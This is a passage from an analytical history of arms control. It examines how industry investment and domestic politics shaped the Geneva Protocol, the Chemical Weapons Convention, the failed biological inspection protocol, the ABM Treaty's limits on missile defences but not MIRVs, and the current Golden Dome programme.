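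Investment has not always turned the chemical and biotechnology industry against weapons bans. The chemical industry fought hard against a ban in 1925, but half a century later it was helping to write the Chemical Weapons Convention. American drug and biotechnology companies also supported that convention, but they objected when governments proposed similar inspections for biological weapons.

### The campaign against the Geneva Protocol

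The US Army created its Chemical Warfare Service during the First World War and nearly abolished it afterwards. General Amos Fries ran a publicity campaign to save it, and in 1920 it became permanent with Fries as its chief. By the time states agreed on the Geneva Protocol in June 1925, the service had lobbying experience and many allies.

Fries and his allies argued that gas was kinder than other weapons. Fries called it "the most powerful and the most humane method of warfare ever invented", according to Alexander Street, a publisher of historical documents. Opponents of the protocol often cited the finding that 25% of soldiers hit by artillery shells died, compared with 3% of gas casualties, according to the reference publisher EBSCO. This comparison left out the lasting damage to survivors' lungs and eyes from gas.

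They also said a ban would leave the country unprepared. In August 1925 more than a thousand members of the American Chemical Society, meeting in Los Angeles, declared the protocol a menace to humanity and to American safety. According to a press report in Papers Past, they expected ratification to hamper defence research. But the protocol banned only use, so research and production could have continued. The more realistic worry was probably that Congress would stop paying for a weapon the country had promised not to use.

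The American Legion, the Veterans of Foreign Wars and the Association of Military Surgeons joined the campaign against ratification, so it did not look like an industry defending its sales. *U.S. Ratification Failure*, an online history, calls the veterans' position the most surprising, since many of them had been through gas attacks. In late 1926, according to Papers Past's *Poison Gas*, Legion members asked President Coolidge to withdraw his support, saying the country should never go to war with its hands tied.

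The Senate Foreign Relations Committee backed the protocol, but its supporters expected to lose in the full Senate and withdrew it after only one day of debate there. NTI, an American research organisation, attributes the failure to lobbying by the Chemical Warfare Service and the chemical industry. Soldiers, chemists, manufacturers and veterans campaigned together, so it is hard to say how much the manufacturers contributed.

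Their opposition was one difference from 1922, when the Senate approved a treaty from the Washington Naval Conference that also banned gas but never came into force. Another was that a senator had sat in the American delegation to that conference, which NTI suggests may have made the Senate more receptive to its work.

Lobbying also doesn't explain all of the 49 years the United States took to ratify the protocol. After the Second World War, President Truman withdrew it from the Senate along with other inactive treaties, and for years few people paid it any attention. In 1970 President Nixon asked the Senate to approve it, and that September the American Chemical Society dropped its long opposition and backed him. The remaining delay came mainly from a dispute over whether the protocol covered tear gas and herbicides.

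### Why the chemical companies changed sides

The Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA), whose members owned more than 90% of American chemical production capacity, began supporting a global ban in 1978. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study for Congress, gives three reasons. The industry no longer made chemical weapons, so it had no sales to protect. It wanted to help write the rules rather than have a finished treaty imposed on it. It also thought that supporting a ban would improve its public image and that opposing one would seriously harm it.

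Winzoski (2011), in *Opting Out of the Iron Triangle*, treats the industry's image as the most important factor. In 1966 and 1967, students held hundreds of demonstrations when recruiters from Dow, which made napalm, visited their campuses. Seven makers of the herbicide Agent Orange later paid about $180 million to settle a lawsuit by Vietnam veterans. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people.

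The settlement and the Bhopal disaster came too late to explain why the CMA changed its position in 1978, but they may explain why it became more committed afterwards. In 1987 its board formally adopted a policy of working for the treaty. In 1990 Occidental Chemical refused to sell the Army an ingredient for its new binary nerve gas shells. The order was tiny for a company of that size, so Occidental lost little revenue by refusing it, and it avoided another association with chemical warfare.

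The chemical industry also had fairly little to hide. Vaynman and Volpe point out that chemical companies were used to government inspectors because of safety and environmental laws. By the 1990s the industry's technology was old and widespread, and a competitor would learn little of value from most plants.

European and Japanese companies also moved toward supporting a ban on chemical weapons. In September 1989, about 400 delegates from more than 60 countries met in Canberra. They included representatives of about 95% of the world's chemical production. Trade associations from the United States, Western Europe, Japan, Canada and Australia pledged to work for a global ban. Industry experts then met regularly in Geneva to advise the diplomats writing the treaty.

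### What the companies obtained

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans toxic chemicals according to their purpose. A company may make a poisonous substance for a peaceful use, in quantities that fit that use, but nobody may make it as a weapon. This rule protected civilian products and also covered weapons that no one had yet invented.

The negotiators also sorted chemicals into lists called schedules and set stricter rules for those with fewer civilian uses. The Office of Technology Assessment described the main differences.

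| Chemicals | Civilian use | Yearly output at which routine inspections begin | Notice of an inspection | Exports to non-members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: warfare agents and their last ingredients | Little or none | 10 kilograms | 24 hours | Banned |
| Schedule 2: possible agents and other key ingredients | Low to moderate | 10 kilograms to 10 tonnes | 48 hours | Banned after three years |
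| Schedule 3: older agents and common ingredients | High | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | Allowed with a certificate of peaceful use |
| Other organic chemicals | High | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | Unrestricted |

Outside Schedule 1, inspectors can make no more than two routine visits a year to any one site. Companies may cover sensitive equipment, and governments can agree in advance on what inspectors will see at a particular plant. These rules made the treaty less burdensome for the companies most likely to oppose it.

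The companies sometimes asked for more inspection. In June 1991 the Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA) and its foreign counterparts proposed random inspections of every plant capable of making chemical weapons or their ingredients. The draft treaty mostly covered plants in Western countries, so a wider system would spread the burden. It would also make it harder for a government to hide weapons production in an ordinary factory. The US government liked the idea at first, then narrowed it to keep inspectors away from secret military sites. The Office of Technology Assessment found that American negotiators often talked about trade secrets, although protecting military secrets was a much bigger problem for them.

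### What the trial inspections found

Trial inspections tested whether outsiders could detect weapons production without learning too much else. Fred Webber, the CMA's president, told senators in April 1997 that the industry had helped write the inspection rules and tried them out "over and over again", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Industry, business support CWC*.

The results were only partly reassuring. At a hearing printed in the U.S. Senate's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, Kathleen Bailey, a former arms control official then at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, described several government trials. In one, a team collected soil and water a few metres from buildings where workers made rocket propellant, and identified some of the secret ingredients without going inside.

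Teams also visited two ordinary chemical plants. At one, they could detect a batch of a chemical at least three weeks after production had ended. At the other, they worked out the product and some of the steps for making it. Bailey presented these findings as a warning about espionage, but they are also evidence that inspections could work. A test sensitive enough to find traces of nerve gas will also find traces of a company's products.

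The treaty's drafters tried to keep inspections from exposing company secrets by limiting which substances inspectors' instruments could detect and by keeping samples on site where possible. Bailey thought a determined spy could still carry off a sample on a handkerchief. The Office of Technology Assessment was less worried, because companies that wanted to steal secrets already had many other ways to do it.

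### The 1997 vote in the Senate

The industry's support did not make ratification easy. *U.S. Chemical Executive Backs Chemical Weapons Convention* (Remillard, 1997) quotes a chemical executive who said senators always seemed surprised that the industry, "of all people", favoured the treaty. *The Battle to Obtain U.S. Ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Krepon, Smithson and Parachini, 1997) describes a meeting in July 1996 at which Republican Senate staff lectured industry representatives for an hour on how the treaty would wreck their businesses. By late August some staff were refusing to meet the lobbyists. In September the White House withdrew the treaty to avoid losing the vote.

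Business was also more divided than the CMA's position suggested. The US Business and Industrial Council, which spoke for more than 1,000 mostly family-owned companies, told the Senate that large corporations could afford the paperwork but smaller ones could not. Sterling Chemicals estimated that preparing for and managing one inspection would cost at least $200,000 to $300,000. But the Synthetic Organic Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose roughly 260 members were typically small, supported ratification. The Federation of American Scientists' *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective* put the number of affected companies at about 2,000.

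The treaty's export rules gave companies a reason to fear being left out. The treaty was due to come into force on 29 April 1997 whether or not the United States had joined, and members would soon have to stop trading Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members. In a letter in the Federation of American Scientists' *Business backs the CWC*, Webber warned that the industry could lose hundreds of millions of dollars in foreign sales. That was less than 2% of its $60 billion in exports, but rejecting the treaty would now also cost the industry money. The threat worked because more than 70 countries had already ratified, enough to make it credible.

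Opponents thought the CMA supported the treaty to increase its members' sales. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* suggested that the association hoped to sell more dangerous chemicals to countries such as Iran. The suspicion had some basis, since the Office of Technology Assessment also expected that looser export controls under the treaty would give the industry a strong incentive to support it. But the CMA had backed a ban since 1978, long before anyone had settled the trade rules.

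On 24 April the Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26. In *U.S. Senate Ratification of the CWC*, Parachini (1997), who coordinated a coalition that campaigned for the treaty, credits the CMA with a major campaign. Parachini thinks the CMA's support mattered because the industry would face the inspections and had helped defeat the Geneva Protocol. But industry had also supported the treaty in 1996, when it nearly failed. The changes since then were mostly political. The presidential election was over, the deadline was close, and the White House had started to campaign seriously and to bargain with Republican leaders.

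That bargaining produced 28 conditions. One forbids inspectors to take samples out of the United States, which Krepon thinks sets a damaging example for countries such as China, Russia and Iran. The treaty already had ways to protect business secrets, so the condition added little protection for companies. It may also have made cheating easier elsewhere.

### The biological protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol that would add declarations and visits to laboratories and factories. In July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the United States would not accept the draft.

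The drug makers' association, PhRMA, had objected to routine visits throughout the talks, though it was more willing to accept investigations of suspected violations. PhRMA and the Biotechnology Industry Organization thought biology was different from chemistry. Both had supported the chemical convention in 1997, so they were not against arms control or inspectors in general.

A chemical company can often show inspectors its tanks without revealing much, but a biotechnology company's most valuable property may be the microbe inside the tank, which a competitor might be able to grow from a small sample. Quantity thresholds are also less useful in biology. A rule that starts at 200 tonnes exempts many chemical plants, but even a small biological laboratory may matter because germs multiply. Drug companies also worried that the public might take a visit by weapons inspectors as a sign of guilt.

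The biotechnology industry grew quickly after scientists developed the basic technique for genetic engineering in 1973. By 2000, regulators had approved more than 125 genetically engineered drugs. Vaynman and Volpe argue that the wide civilian use of biotechnology made intrusive inspections too damaging, and note that biotechnology companies opposed inspections far more actively than chemical companies did.

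The US government had further reasons of its own. Mahley said the protocol would not catch cheats, would endanger business and defence secrets, and might weaken export controls. The government also plainly had laboratories that it did not want foreigners to visit. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed several secret American projects on defence against germ weapons, including one that built a small germ plant from commercially available equipment.

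People still disagree about how much the companies mattered, but two facts suggest that the companies did not decide the outcome. Mahley said that no amendment could fix the protocol, whereas a government concerned mainly about its drug companies might have been satisfied with better protection for trade secrets. And European governments with large drug industries, including Britain and Germany, supported the draft.

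But the companies' objections are hard to separate from the government's, and industry probably did more to weaken the protocol than to defeat it. Companies and several governments had pressed for years to protect secrets, which left the draft with weak visits in which the host would largely decide what visitors saw. The United States then rejected the protocol partly because it was too weak to catch violators.

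### What decided which side industry took

| | Geneva Protocol, 1925–26 | Chemical Weapons Convention | Biological protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the companies sell the weapon? | Some had during the war | No longer | No |
| Cost of inspections to them | None, as there were no inspections | Moderate | Potentially high |
| Effect on reputation | Opposition could pass for patriotism | Support helped repair a bad image | A visit might arouse suspicion |
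| When industry became involved | After states had agreed on the text | About 14 years before the text was final | During the talks, largely as a critic |

Companies have reasons to resist other than selling the weapon. Drug companies fought inspections even though they had no germ weapons to sell, and the manufacturers of 1925 fought a ban that included no inspections. Reputation mattered in both cases, but it did not always help the ban.

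Early involvement seems to have helped, since chemical companies got rules they could accept and then defended them in the Senate. But their involvement may have been partly a result of their attitude toward the treaty, because an industry with little to lose from a treaty has more reason to spend years improving it. Drug companies also had several years to influence the biological protocol, and they used them mainly to argue for fewer visits.

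The size of the civilian industry explains much less. Chemical manufacturing was enormous by 1993, yet its companies accepted the most intrusive inspections that any arms control treaty had required, because the chemical weapons treaty did not restrict nearly all of their products and its inspections threatened few valuable secrets. Drug companies were equally content with the 1972 ban on germ weapons, which did not affect their medicines, and objected only when governments wanted to inspect their plants.

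Acting earlier might have made biological weapons inspections easier to establish, though not the ban itself. In 1972 there was no genetic engineering industry to object to inspections, but the Soviet Union would not have accepted inspectors, and the United States did not insist on them. By the time governments tried to add inspections in the 1990s, companies had billions of dollars' worth of secrets to protect.

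## Missile defences and multiple warheads: two technologies in one negotiation

Between 1969 and 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over two new technologies, missile defences and missiles that carry several separately aimed warheads. They agreed to limit the defences, which both countries had started to build, but not the multiple-warhead missiles, which neither had deployed when the talks opened in November 1969. If weapons are easiest to ban before militaries invest in them, the multiple-warhead missiles should have been easier to limit.

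### How one technology answered the other

An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system tracks incoming warheads with radar and fires interceptor missiles to destroy them. A multiple independently targetable reentry vehicle (MIRV) is one of several warheads on a single missile, each of which can be aimed at a different target.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has 100 interceptors that never miss. If an enemy fires 100 missiles with one warhead each, no warheads get through. If each missile carries three, 200 warheads get through without the enemy building any new silos.

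MIRVs also make striking first more tempting. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be fairly sure of destroying one silo. With one warhead on each missile, the attacker could fire all its missiles and destroy only half of the other side's. With three warheads on each, it could destroy all 1,000 silos with 667 missiles and keep 333 in reserve.

*Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger 2016), a history based on American archives, describes the Soviet defences around Moscow as the trigger for the American MIRV programme. The dates fit this account only loosely, since President Johnson authorised the programme in January 1965, before the Moscow system became a pressing worry in Washington in 1966. Officials justified MIRVs both as a hedge against future Soviet defences and as a cheap way to add firepower.

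### What each side had by 1969

In December 1966 Johnson proposed a freeze on offensive and defensive missiles. The Soviet Union was well behind in long-range missiles and wanted to catch up first. When Johnson pressed the Soviet premier, Aleksey Kosygin, at a meeting in New Jersey the following summer, Kosygin kept changing the subject. Johnson then approved Sentinel, a limited missile defence system.

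President Nixon replaced Sentinel with Safeguard in March 1969. He planned 12 sites, 19 radars and several hundred interceptors, starting at two American missile bases. Nine days before the announcement, David Packard, the deputy defence secretary, had told Nixon and his advisers that there was "no simple rationale or basis for going ahead", according to the *Minutes of National Security Council Meeting* (1969). In August the Senate tied on an amendment to stop Safeguard, and Vice President Spiro Agnew broke the tie in Safeguard's favour.

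The United States first tested a MIRV in flight on 16 August 1968. By June 1969 it had flown seven tests of its land-based version and scheduled 21 more for the following year. The Soviet Union had tested clusters of warheads that fell around a single target, but it did not test MIRVs until 1973.

Both countries had therefore begun building missile defences, and the Soviet Union was already deploying them. MIRVs were still being tested, and only by one side.

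### The chance to stop the tests

In the spring of 1969 Gerard Smith, who ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and was about to lead the American negotiators, proposed a freeze called "Stop Where We Are". The United States and the Soviet Union would stop adding missiles and defences and stop testing new ones, though research could continue. His agency estimated that 79% of American land-based missiles would survive a Soviet first strike in 1978 under the freeze, compared with 44% without an agreement.

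The freeze had to cover MIRV tests because satellites and radar could probably detect them. Once a missile was in its silo, nobody could tell from outside how many warheads it carried, and the Soviet Union would not accept inspectors. A ban therefore had to come before either country had tested enough to trust the weapon.

American intelligence officials thought a complete freeze would be the easiest agreement to check, because any activity would look suspicious. But Richard Helms, the CIA's director, warned that clouds permanently covered more than half of the areas his agency searched. A ban on MIRV tests was also hard to draft, because these tests involve releasing several objects in space and manoeuvring between releases, and some satellites do similar things. The National Reconnaissance Office's *Meeting of the Verification Group Principals* (1969) records that a government panel could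 not define a ban that would stop MIRV tests without also stopping American spy satellites.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected to controlling MIRV technology at all. Their representative, Major General Royal Allison, called it neither feasible nor desirable, according to the State Department's *Minutes of a Review Group Meeting*. Smith replied that arms control was all about controlling technology, and that the existing treaty restricting nuclear tests already did so.

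Nixon briefly seemed open to a pause in MIRV testing. According to the State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting* from June 1969, he asked General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, "Why not stop testing for a year?" Wheeler said this would bother him because the United States could not yet be satisfied with its MIRVs. When Nixon asked why they were important, Wheeler answered that they could hit more targets, an argument about military capability rather than factories or careers.

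Funding did matter to Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger. In *A New Approach to Arms Control*, a 1983 essay in Time, he recalled that the administration had been reluctant to give up its only funded programme for countering the Soviet missile build-up, and that the Soviet Union had ignored American hints about a MIRV ban. Arms Control Wonk (2009), a specialist blog, calls his account "a bit disingenuous" and asks why anyone would merely hint at something so important. The archives support this criticism, since they show that Nixon had forbidden his negotiators to raise the subject in the first round of talks.

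The Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution urging a halt to new deployments. In April 1970 the White House finally offered a MIRV ban, but Kieninger thinks Kissinger had designed the offer to fail.

| | American offer | Soviet reply |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Banned | Allowed |
| Production | Allowed | Banned |
| Deployment | Banned | Banned |
| Inspectors on the ground | Required | None |

Each side's terms suited its own position. Under the American terms, the United States, which had already done many of its tests, could have gone on making MIRVs, while the Soviet Union would never have learned whether its own worked. The Soviet terms would have required the Americans to stop making a weapon they had nearly perfected while Soviet engineers caught up.

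By the end of that summer the United States had finished its tests and put the first MIRVs in silos. A test ban would by then have frozen the American lead, and Soviet negotiators would no longer consider one. Nobody knows whether they would have agreed in 1969, because Nixon did not let Smith make the offer.

The Soviet Union began deploying MIRVs in 1974. Kissinger had expected the American lead to last longer, and in March 1973 he told a colleague that unlimited Soviet MIRVs would create "an unbelievable strategic problem". He asked the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, to stop testing them on land-based missiles, but Brezhnev refused. In November 1974 the Americans settled for a tentative ceiling of 1,320 MIRV-carrying missiles on each side.

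### What the ABM Treaty limited

Nixon and Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The treaty mostly limited the number and location of missile defences, but it also contained a pre-emptive ban.

| Provision | What it did | Did it affect anything already there? |
|---|---|---|
| Article III | Allowed two sites per country, one round the capital and one round a missile field, each with up to 100 interceptors | Yes, one American site had to close |
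| Article I | Forbade a nationwide defence, or a base for one | It ended the plan for 12 Safeguard sites |
| Article V | Forbade developing, testing or deploying defences at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers | Almost entirely pre-emptive |
| Article VI | Forbade giving other weapons, such as anti-aircraft missiles, the ability to stop long-range missiles | Mostly pre-emptive |
| Agreed Statement D | Required the two countries to agree on limits for systems using "other physical principles", such as lasers | Pre-emptive |
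| 1974 protocol | Cut the two sites to one | No, neither country had begun its second site |

What each side had already built shaped the limits on missile-defence sites. As the State Department (1972) explained to Nixon, the Soviet Union could keep its system round Moscow and the United States could finish the one it was building near Grand Forks, North Dakota. Only the site at Malmstrom, Montana, where construction had just started, had to be abandoned. The two governments had discussed simpler rules. In April 1970 the Americans suggested allowing defences only round the capitals, and the Soviet Union quickly agreed, but the United States was building its defences at missile fields and had none round Washington. In July 1971 the chief Soviet negotiator explored a total ban on missile defences, and Smith wanted to propose one, but Nixon refused.

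Negotiators were much stricter about systems that did not exist yet. The *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972) records an understanding that neither country would develop, test or deploy an interceptor with more than one independently guided warhead. The same delegations did not restrict multiple warheads on offensive missiles, where the United States was already using them.

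These details fit the timing claim well. Both governments gave up future defences almost completely and kept nearly everything they had built. But they also had no proof that the future systems would work, so low expectations of those systems may have helped them agree as much as the lack of investment did.

### Why they limited defences and not warheads

On timing alone, MIRVs should have been the easier of the two to stop, so something else must have mattered more.

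The most obvious possible explanation is that missile defences were less useful than MIRVs. Many experts doubted that defences could cope with a determined attack. In 1969 Smith's agency calculated that 400 large Soviet missiles might one day carry 3,200 accurate warheads, against Safeguard's few hundred interceptors. MIRVs had problems too, but nobody doubted that they could add warheads cheaply. They could double or triple the number of warheads in existing US silos, while Safeguard needed new radars and sites.

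Officials also worried that defences would make war more likely, because a country that thought it could block the other's retaliation might be tempted to strike first. Scharre and Lamberth list missile defences among the weapons that states have tried to regulate because they could make a crisis unstable. MIRVs carried a similar danger, but Nixon still wanted them. Fear of instability can therefore explain why missile defences were limited and MIRVs were not only if leaders also thought they had little to gain from defences.

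Limits on defences had a clearer advantage in verification, because a large ABM radar takes years to build and is hard to hide from a satellite. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, notes that the two countries checked some arms treaties using satellites, and presumably spies, and others using inspectors as well. Under later treaties, inspectors counted warheads by looking at the front of a missile. Without inspectors in 1970, a MIRV ban would have had to rely on watching tests.

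The two countries' relative progress in each technology probably mattered too. Each had one missile defence system finished or well under way, so an equal limit required them to give up about the same amount. Only the United States had tested MIRVs, so any ban would have taken away its lead. This fits the theory that investment is the greatest obstacle to a ban when one side has invested much more than the other.

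All of these explanations predict the same outcome, so a single pair of technologies can't distinguish between them. The two decisions also affected each other. Packard wrote in July 1970 that MIRVs would be easier to defend in Congress if the Soviet Union kept some missile defence. A complete ban on missile defences would have removed one of the main arguments for MIRVs.

The treaty then removed most of that argument, because with Soviet interceptors capped at 200, and later at 100, the United States hardly needed thousands of extra warheads to get past them. According to *Nixon and Arms Control*, some officials and outside experts had predicted that strict limits on defences would end the pressure to build more offensive weapons. But the United States went on deploying MIRVs, because by then it had other uses for them and a programme in full production. This looks like entrenchment, although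 Wheeler's answer about targets shows that from the start the military had wanted MIRVs for more than beating defences.

Timing did matter for MIRVs in a narrower way. In June 1969 a test ban could still have kept both countries from getting a reliable weapon, and satellites could have policed it. By the autumn of 1970 a ban could no longer have done this, and satellites could no longer have policed it. What was learned from tests had ended the opportunity before large numbers of missiles, crews or contracts had built up.

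### The Strategic Defense Initiative

In March 1983 President Reagan called for research into a defence that could make nuclear missiles obsolete. The resulting programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative, included space-based lasers and interceptors, which Article V of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty forbade the United States to develop or test.

In October 1985 the Reagan administration announced a new reading of the ABM Treaty. It argued that the definition of an ABM system listed the missiles, launchers and radars of 1972, so Article V covered only those. It said Agreed Statement D would have been pointless if the treaty already banned newer technologies. On this reading, the United States could test a laser in space and would have to consult the Soviet Union only before deploying it.

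Critics replied that the treaty defined a system by its function, countering long-range missiles, and listed those parts only as what such systems "currently" consisted of. On their reading, Statement D still had a purpose because it dealt with new technologies at fixed land sites, which Article V did not ban. The critics had the better argument. The State Department had told Nixon in 1972 that the definition was about function, although the relevant passage concerned deploying future systems and did not directly discuss testing them.

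The administration insisted that its broad reading was correct but said it would keep the programme within the narrow one. From 1987 Congress refused to fund tests that went further, which helped the pre-emptive ban hold.

Meanwhile, the Soviet Union was breaking a different rule. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outward, but the Soviets had built a huge one near Krasnoyarsk, in the middle of Siberia. Reagan instructed American delegates to a review of the treaty to seek the radar's removal (State Department, *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988, Volume XLIV, Part 1*). The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 and took the radar down. The radar was hard to hide from satellites, unlike Soviet biological weapons.

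### Leaving the treaty

Either country could leave the treaty on six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. In 1972 the American delegation declared that the United States might have grounds to leave if the two countries did not agree on fuller limits for offensive weapons within five years. They missed that deadline, but the United States stayed in the treaty for another quarter of a century.

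The United States left the treaty for a different reason. President George W. Bush wanted a defence against small attacks from countries such as North Korea. In November 2001, Burr wrote in *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* that the administration was determined to get rid of the treaty's limits, though it had postponed some tests while seeking Russian help after the September 11 attacks. Bush gave notice on 13 December 2001, and the withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002. Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)* reports that workers broke ground in Alaska a few days later on a missile defence site that the treaty had prohibited.

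The day after the withdrawal, Russia said it was no longer bound by START II, a 1993 treaty that would have banned MIRVs on land-based missiles but had never come into force. The two countries had failed to stop MIRVs early, and the ban they later negotiated depended on the limit on defences, so it collapsed when that limit ended. The United States nevertheless cut its own land-based missiles to one warhead each by 2014. It could do this without losing the technology because it kept MIRVs on its submarines.

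### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a defence of the whole country against missiles from any adversary, including Russia and China. The programme, now called Golden Dome, includes interceptors in orbit. They could hit a missile in the first minutes of flight, before it releases its warheads, which is the most direct defence against MIRVs. A 1969 agreement to stop MIRVs would have removed much of the case for building these interceptors.

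Trump first put the cost of Golden Dome at $175 billion, and the programme's head, General Michael Guetlein, has raised that to $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates that a system that meets the president's order would cost about $1.2 trillion over twenty years. Space-based interceptors would account for about 70% of the purchase cost. The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* explains that the system CBO priced would need 7,800 interceptors to engage ten targets at a time.

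The estimates cover different periods and probably different systems. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has refused to brief CBO on its plans. In September 2026 Guetlein said that the first stage, due in 2028, would focus on defending against attacks by smaller states and surprise strikes on American leaders, which is much less than Trump ordered.

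Doubts also remain about whether defences can work. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Golden Dome Shield to Cost $1.2 Trillion, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports CBO's view that even the expensive version would probably fail against an all-out attack. Lamb and Grego (2026) reject the project on technical and financial grounds in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*.

### Did the treaty prevent a constituency or delay one?

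The closure of the Grand Forks site is the best evidence that the treaty kept a constituency from forming. The Army finished the site in 1975, after spending roughly $6 billion on Safeguard. The day after it became fully operational, the House of Representatives voted to close it, and the Army shut most of it down within months. With only 100 interceptors, it could not protect much. Twelve sites would have been more useful, and with many more bases involved, many more contractors and members of Congress would have had a reason to defend the programme.

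The ABM Treaty let people keep working on missile defence. It allowed research, and both countries could test fixed, land-based systems at agreed test ranges. The Strategic Defense Initiative gave laboratories and companies billions of dollars without deploying anything. When George W. Bush left the treaty, he had a programme ready to build. By contrast, Nixon completely closed the offensive side of the American biological weapons programme and moved many of its laboratories to other work.

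The treaty, then, mostly delayed the deployment of ground-based defences, though for thirty years. Its effect on space-based interceptors is harder to judge. No treaty has banned them since June 2002, yet 24 years later the United States still has none in service. If Article V had been the main obstacle, the United States would probably have deployed them sooner. Cost and technical difficulty probably explain much of their absence, as low usefulness does for weapons on the seabed.

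A constituency for them is forming now. Twelve contractors passed the first round of ground tests in 2026, and flight tests are due to begin in 2027. The Space Force expects to pay $3.2 billion in prizes before it awards any large production contracts. Congress has given Golden Dome nearly $25 billion, and DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) reports that the programme office has already committed all its available money.

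The programme is not yet secure. *‘There is no Golden Dome’ unless Congress prioritizes funding, general warns* (Novelly, 2026) reported Guetlein's appeal for support in August. In November, Senate appropriators criticised the Pentagon for relying on one-off funding and asked for an independent cost estimate. They also proposed adding $9.4 billion to the regular budget for 2027, which would make the programme harder to cancel.

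## Votes, archives and lobbying records: who resists a ban

The claim that investment makes a weapon harder to ban assumes that the officers, companies and legislators who would lose from a ban have enough influence to stop one. Researchers can check this fairly directly in the United States, because the Senate votes on treaties in public and the government eventually opens many of its files. Historians know much less about other countries. But according to Miller (1984), in *Politics over Promise*, Soviet officials privately told the Carter administration that Brezhnev had "spilled political blood" at home to get the 1974 agreement on missile numbers.

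### Policy as a bargain between agencies

In September 1967 Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, gave a speech explaining why missile defences against the Soviet Union would be futile. He then announced that the United States would build a missile defence against China. The Joint Chiefs of Staff and leading senators called it the beginning of a large system against the Soviet Union. McNamara kept describing it as a defence against China, and President Johnson said nothing.

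Halperin (1972) tried to explain this muddle in *The Decision to Deploy the ABM*. Halperin, who had worked in the Pentagon at the time, thought it a mistake to treat a government as one person with one set of aims. In his alternative, the bureaucratic politics model, policy results from bargaining among agencies and officials with different aims. *The ABM Puzzle* (2006), the opening chapter of his book on the subject, explains that officials struggle over what the president decides and then over how to carry it out. In this case, the early construction looked just as it would have if the aim had been to protect cities from a large Soviet attack.

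In *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, McNamara reported that the Joint Chiefs had again recommended a light missile defence of the whole country and a stronger one for 25 cities. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, says Johnson made his decision under pressure from the Chiefs and from hawks in Congress. He compromised on a small system aimed at China, which gave the Chiefs a start, let McNamara argue for a limit, and spared Johnson an open fight with either the Chiefs or McNamara before an election year.

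*Rationalizing ABM in the 1960s* compares this model with three others, based on the national interest, the military-industrial complex and domestic politics. It concludes that each president's domestic political needs best explain why Johnson justified the system as a defence against China and Nixon as a defence of American missile bases. Neither that explanation nor this model treats contractors as the main cause, and the two overlap because much of Johnson's political problem came from the Chiefs and their Senate allies.

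If the model is right, a president deciding on a ban considers more than the country's gains and losses, because the agency that would lose the weapon helps write the proposal and can complain to Congress if it loses the argument.

### Why presidents want the generals' approval

The scholars who developed the theory of nuclear arms control around 1961 worried mainly about whether agreements would be useful and verifiable, and whether the Soviet Union would negotiate seriously. By 1984 Miller thought all three problems had proved manageable but the results were still disappointing. He put much of the blame on American domestic politics.

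A treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, so 34 senators can stop it. Presidents believe, probably correctly, that they need the military's endorsement to win enough votes, which gives the Joint Chiefs influence long before any vote. President Carter wrote in his memoirs that he had to keep them satisfied with the American position in the talks on SALT II, a 1979 treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons. Miller also thinks that Nixon and Kissinger passed up a ban on multiple warheads partly because winning over the Chiefs and the defence secretary would have been too difficult politically.

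The Chiefs have usually supported treaties once a president has signed them. According to Miller, this is because they had already got what they wanted while the government was working out its position. A researcher who looked only at their Senate testimony would badly underestimate their resistance.

Several of the obstacles Miller describes have nothing to do with investment in a weapon. A new administration typically spends about a year reviewing its predecessor's policy, and election campaigns can take up another. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan ended the chances of ratifying SALT II, which was already unpopular. Presidents can overrule their agencies if they take personal control, as Nixon did during the first round of strategic arms talks.

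### Paying for support

A president who can't ignore opponents may be able to buy their support with a side payment, a concession on a different matter. Kennedy wanted to ban all nuclear tests. The Joint Chiefs would not support that, so he settled for the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which allowed tests underground. (A dispute with the Soviet Union over inspections also stood in the way of a complete ban.)

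Even then, the Chiefs made their support conditional on four safeguards: an active programme of underground tests, well-funded weapons laboratories, the ability to resume atmospheric tests quickly, and better detection of foreign tests. Kennedy agreed, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. The United States carried out about twice as many nuclear tests after the treaty as it had before. The treaty stopped American and Soviet tests from spreading fallout through the air, but it barely slowed the development of weapons, partly because of the safeguards.

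In 1972, according to Miller, the defence secretary and the Chiefs similarly made a broad programme of new strategic weapons a "fairly explicit condition" of their support for the first strategic arms agreements. The number of deployed American warheads doubled between 1971 and 1980, though not only because of this concession, since missiles with multiple warheads were already in production.

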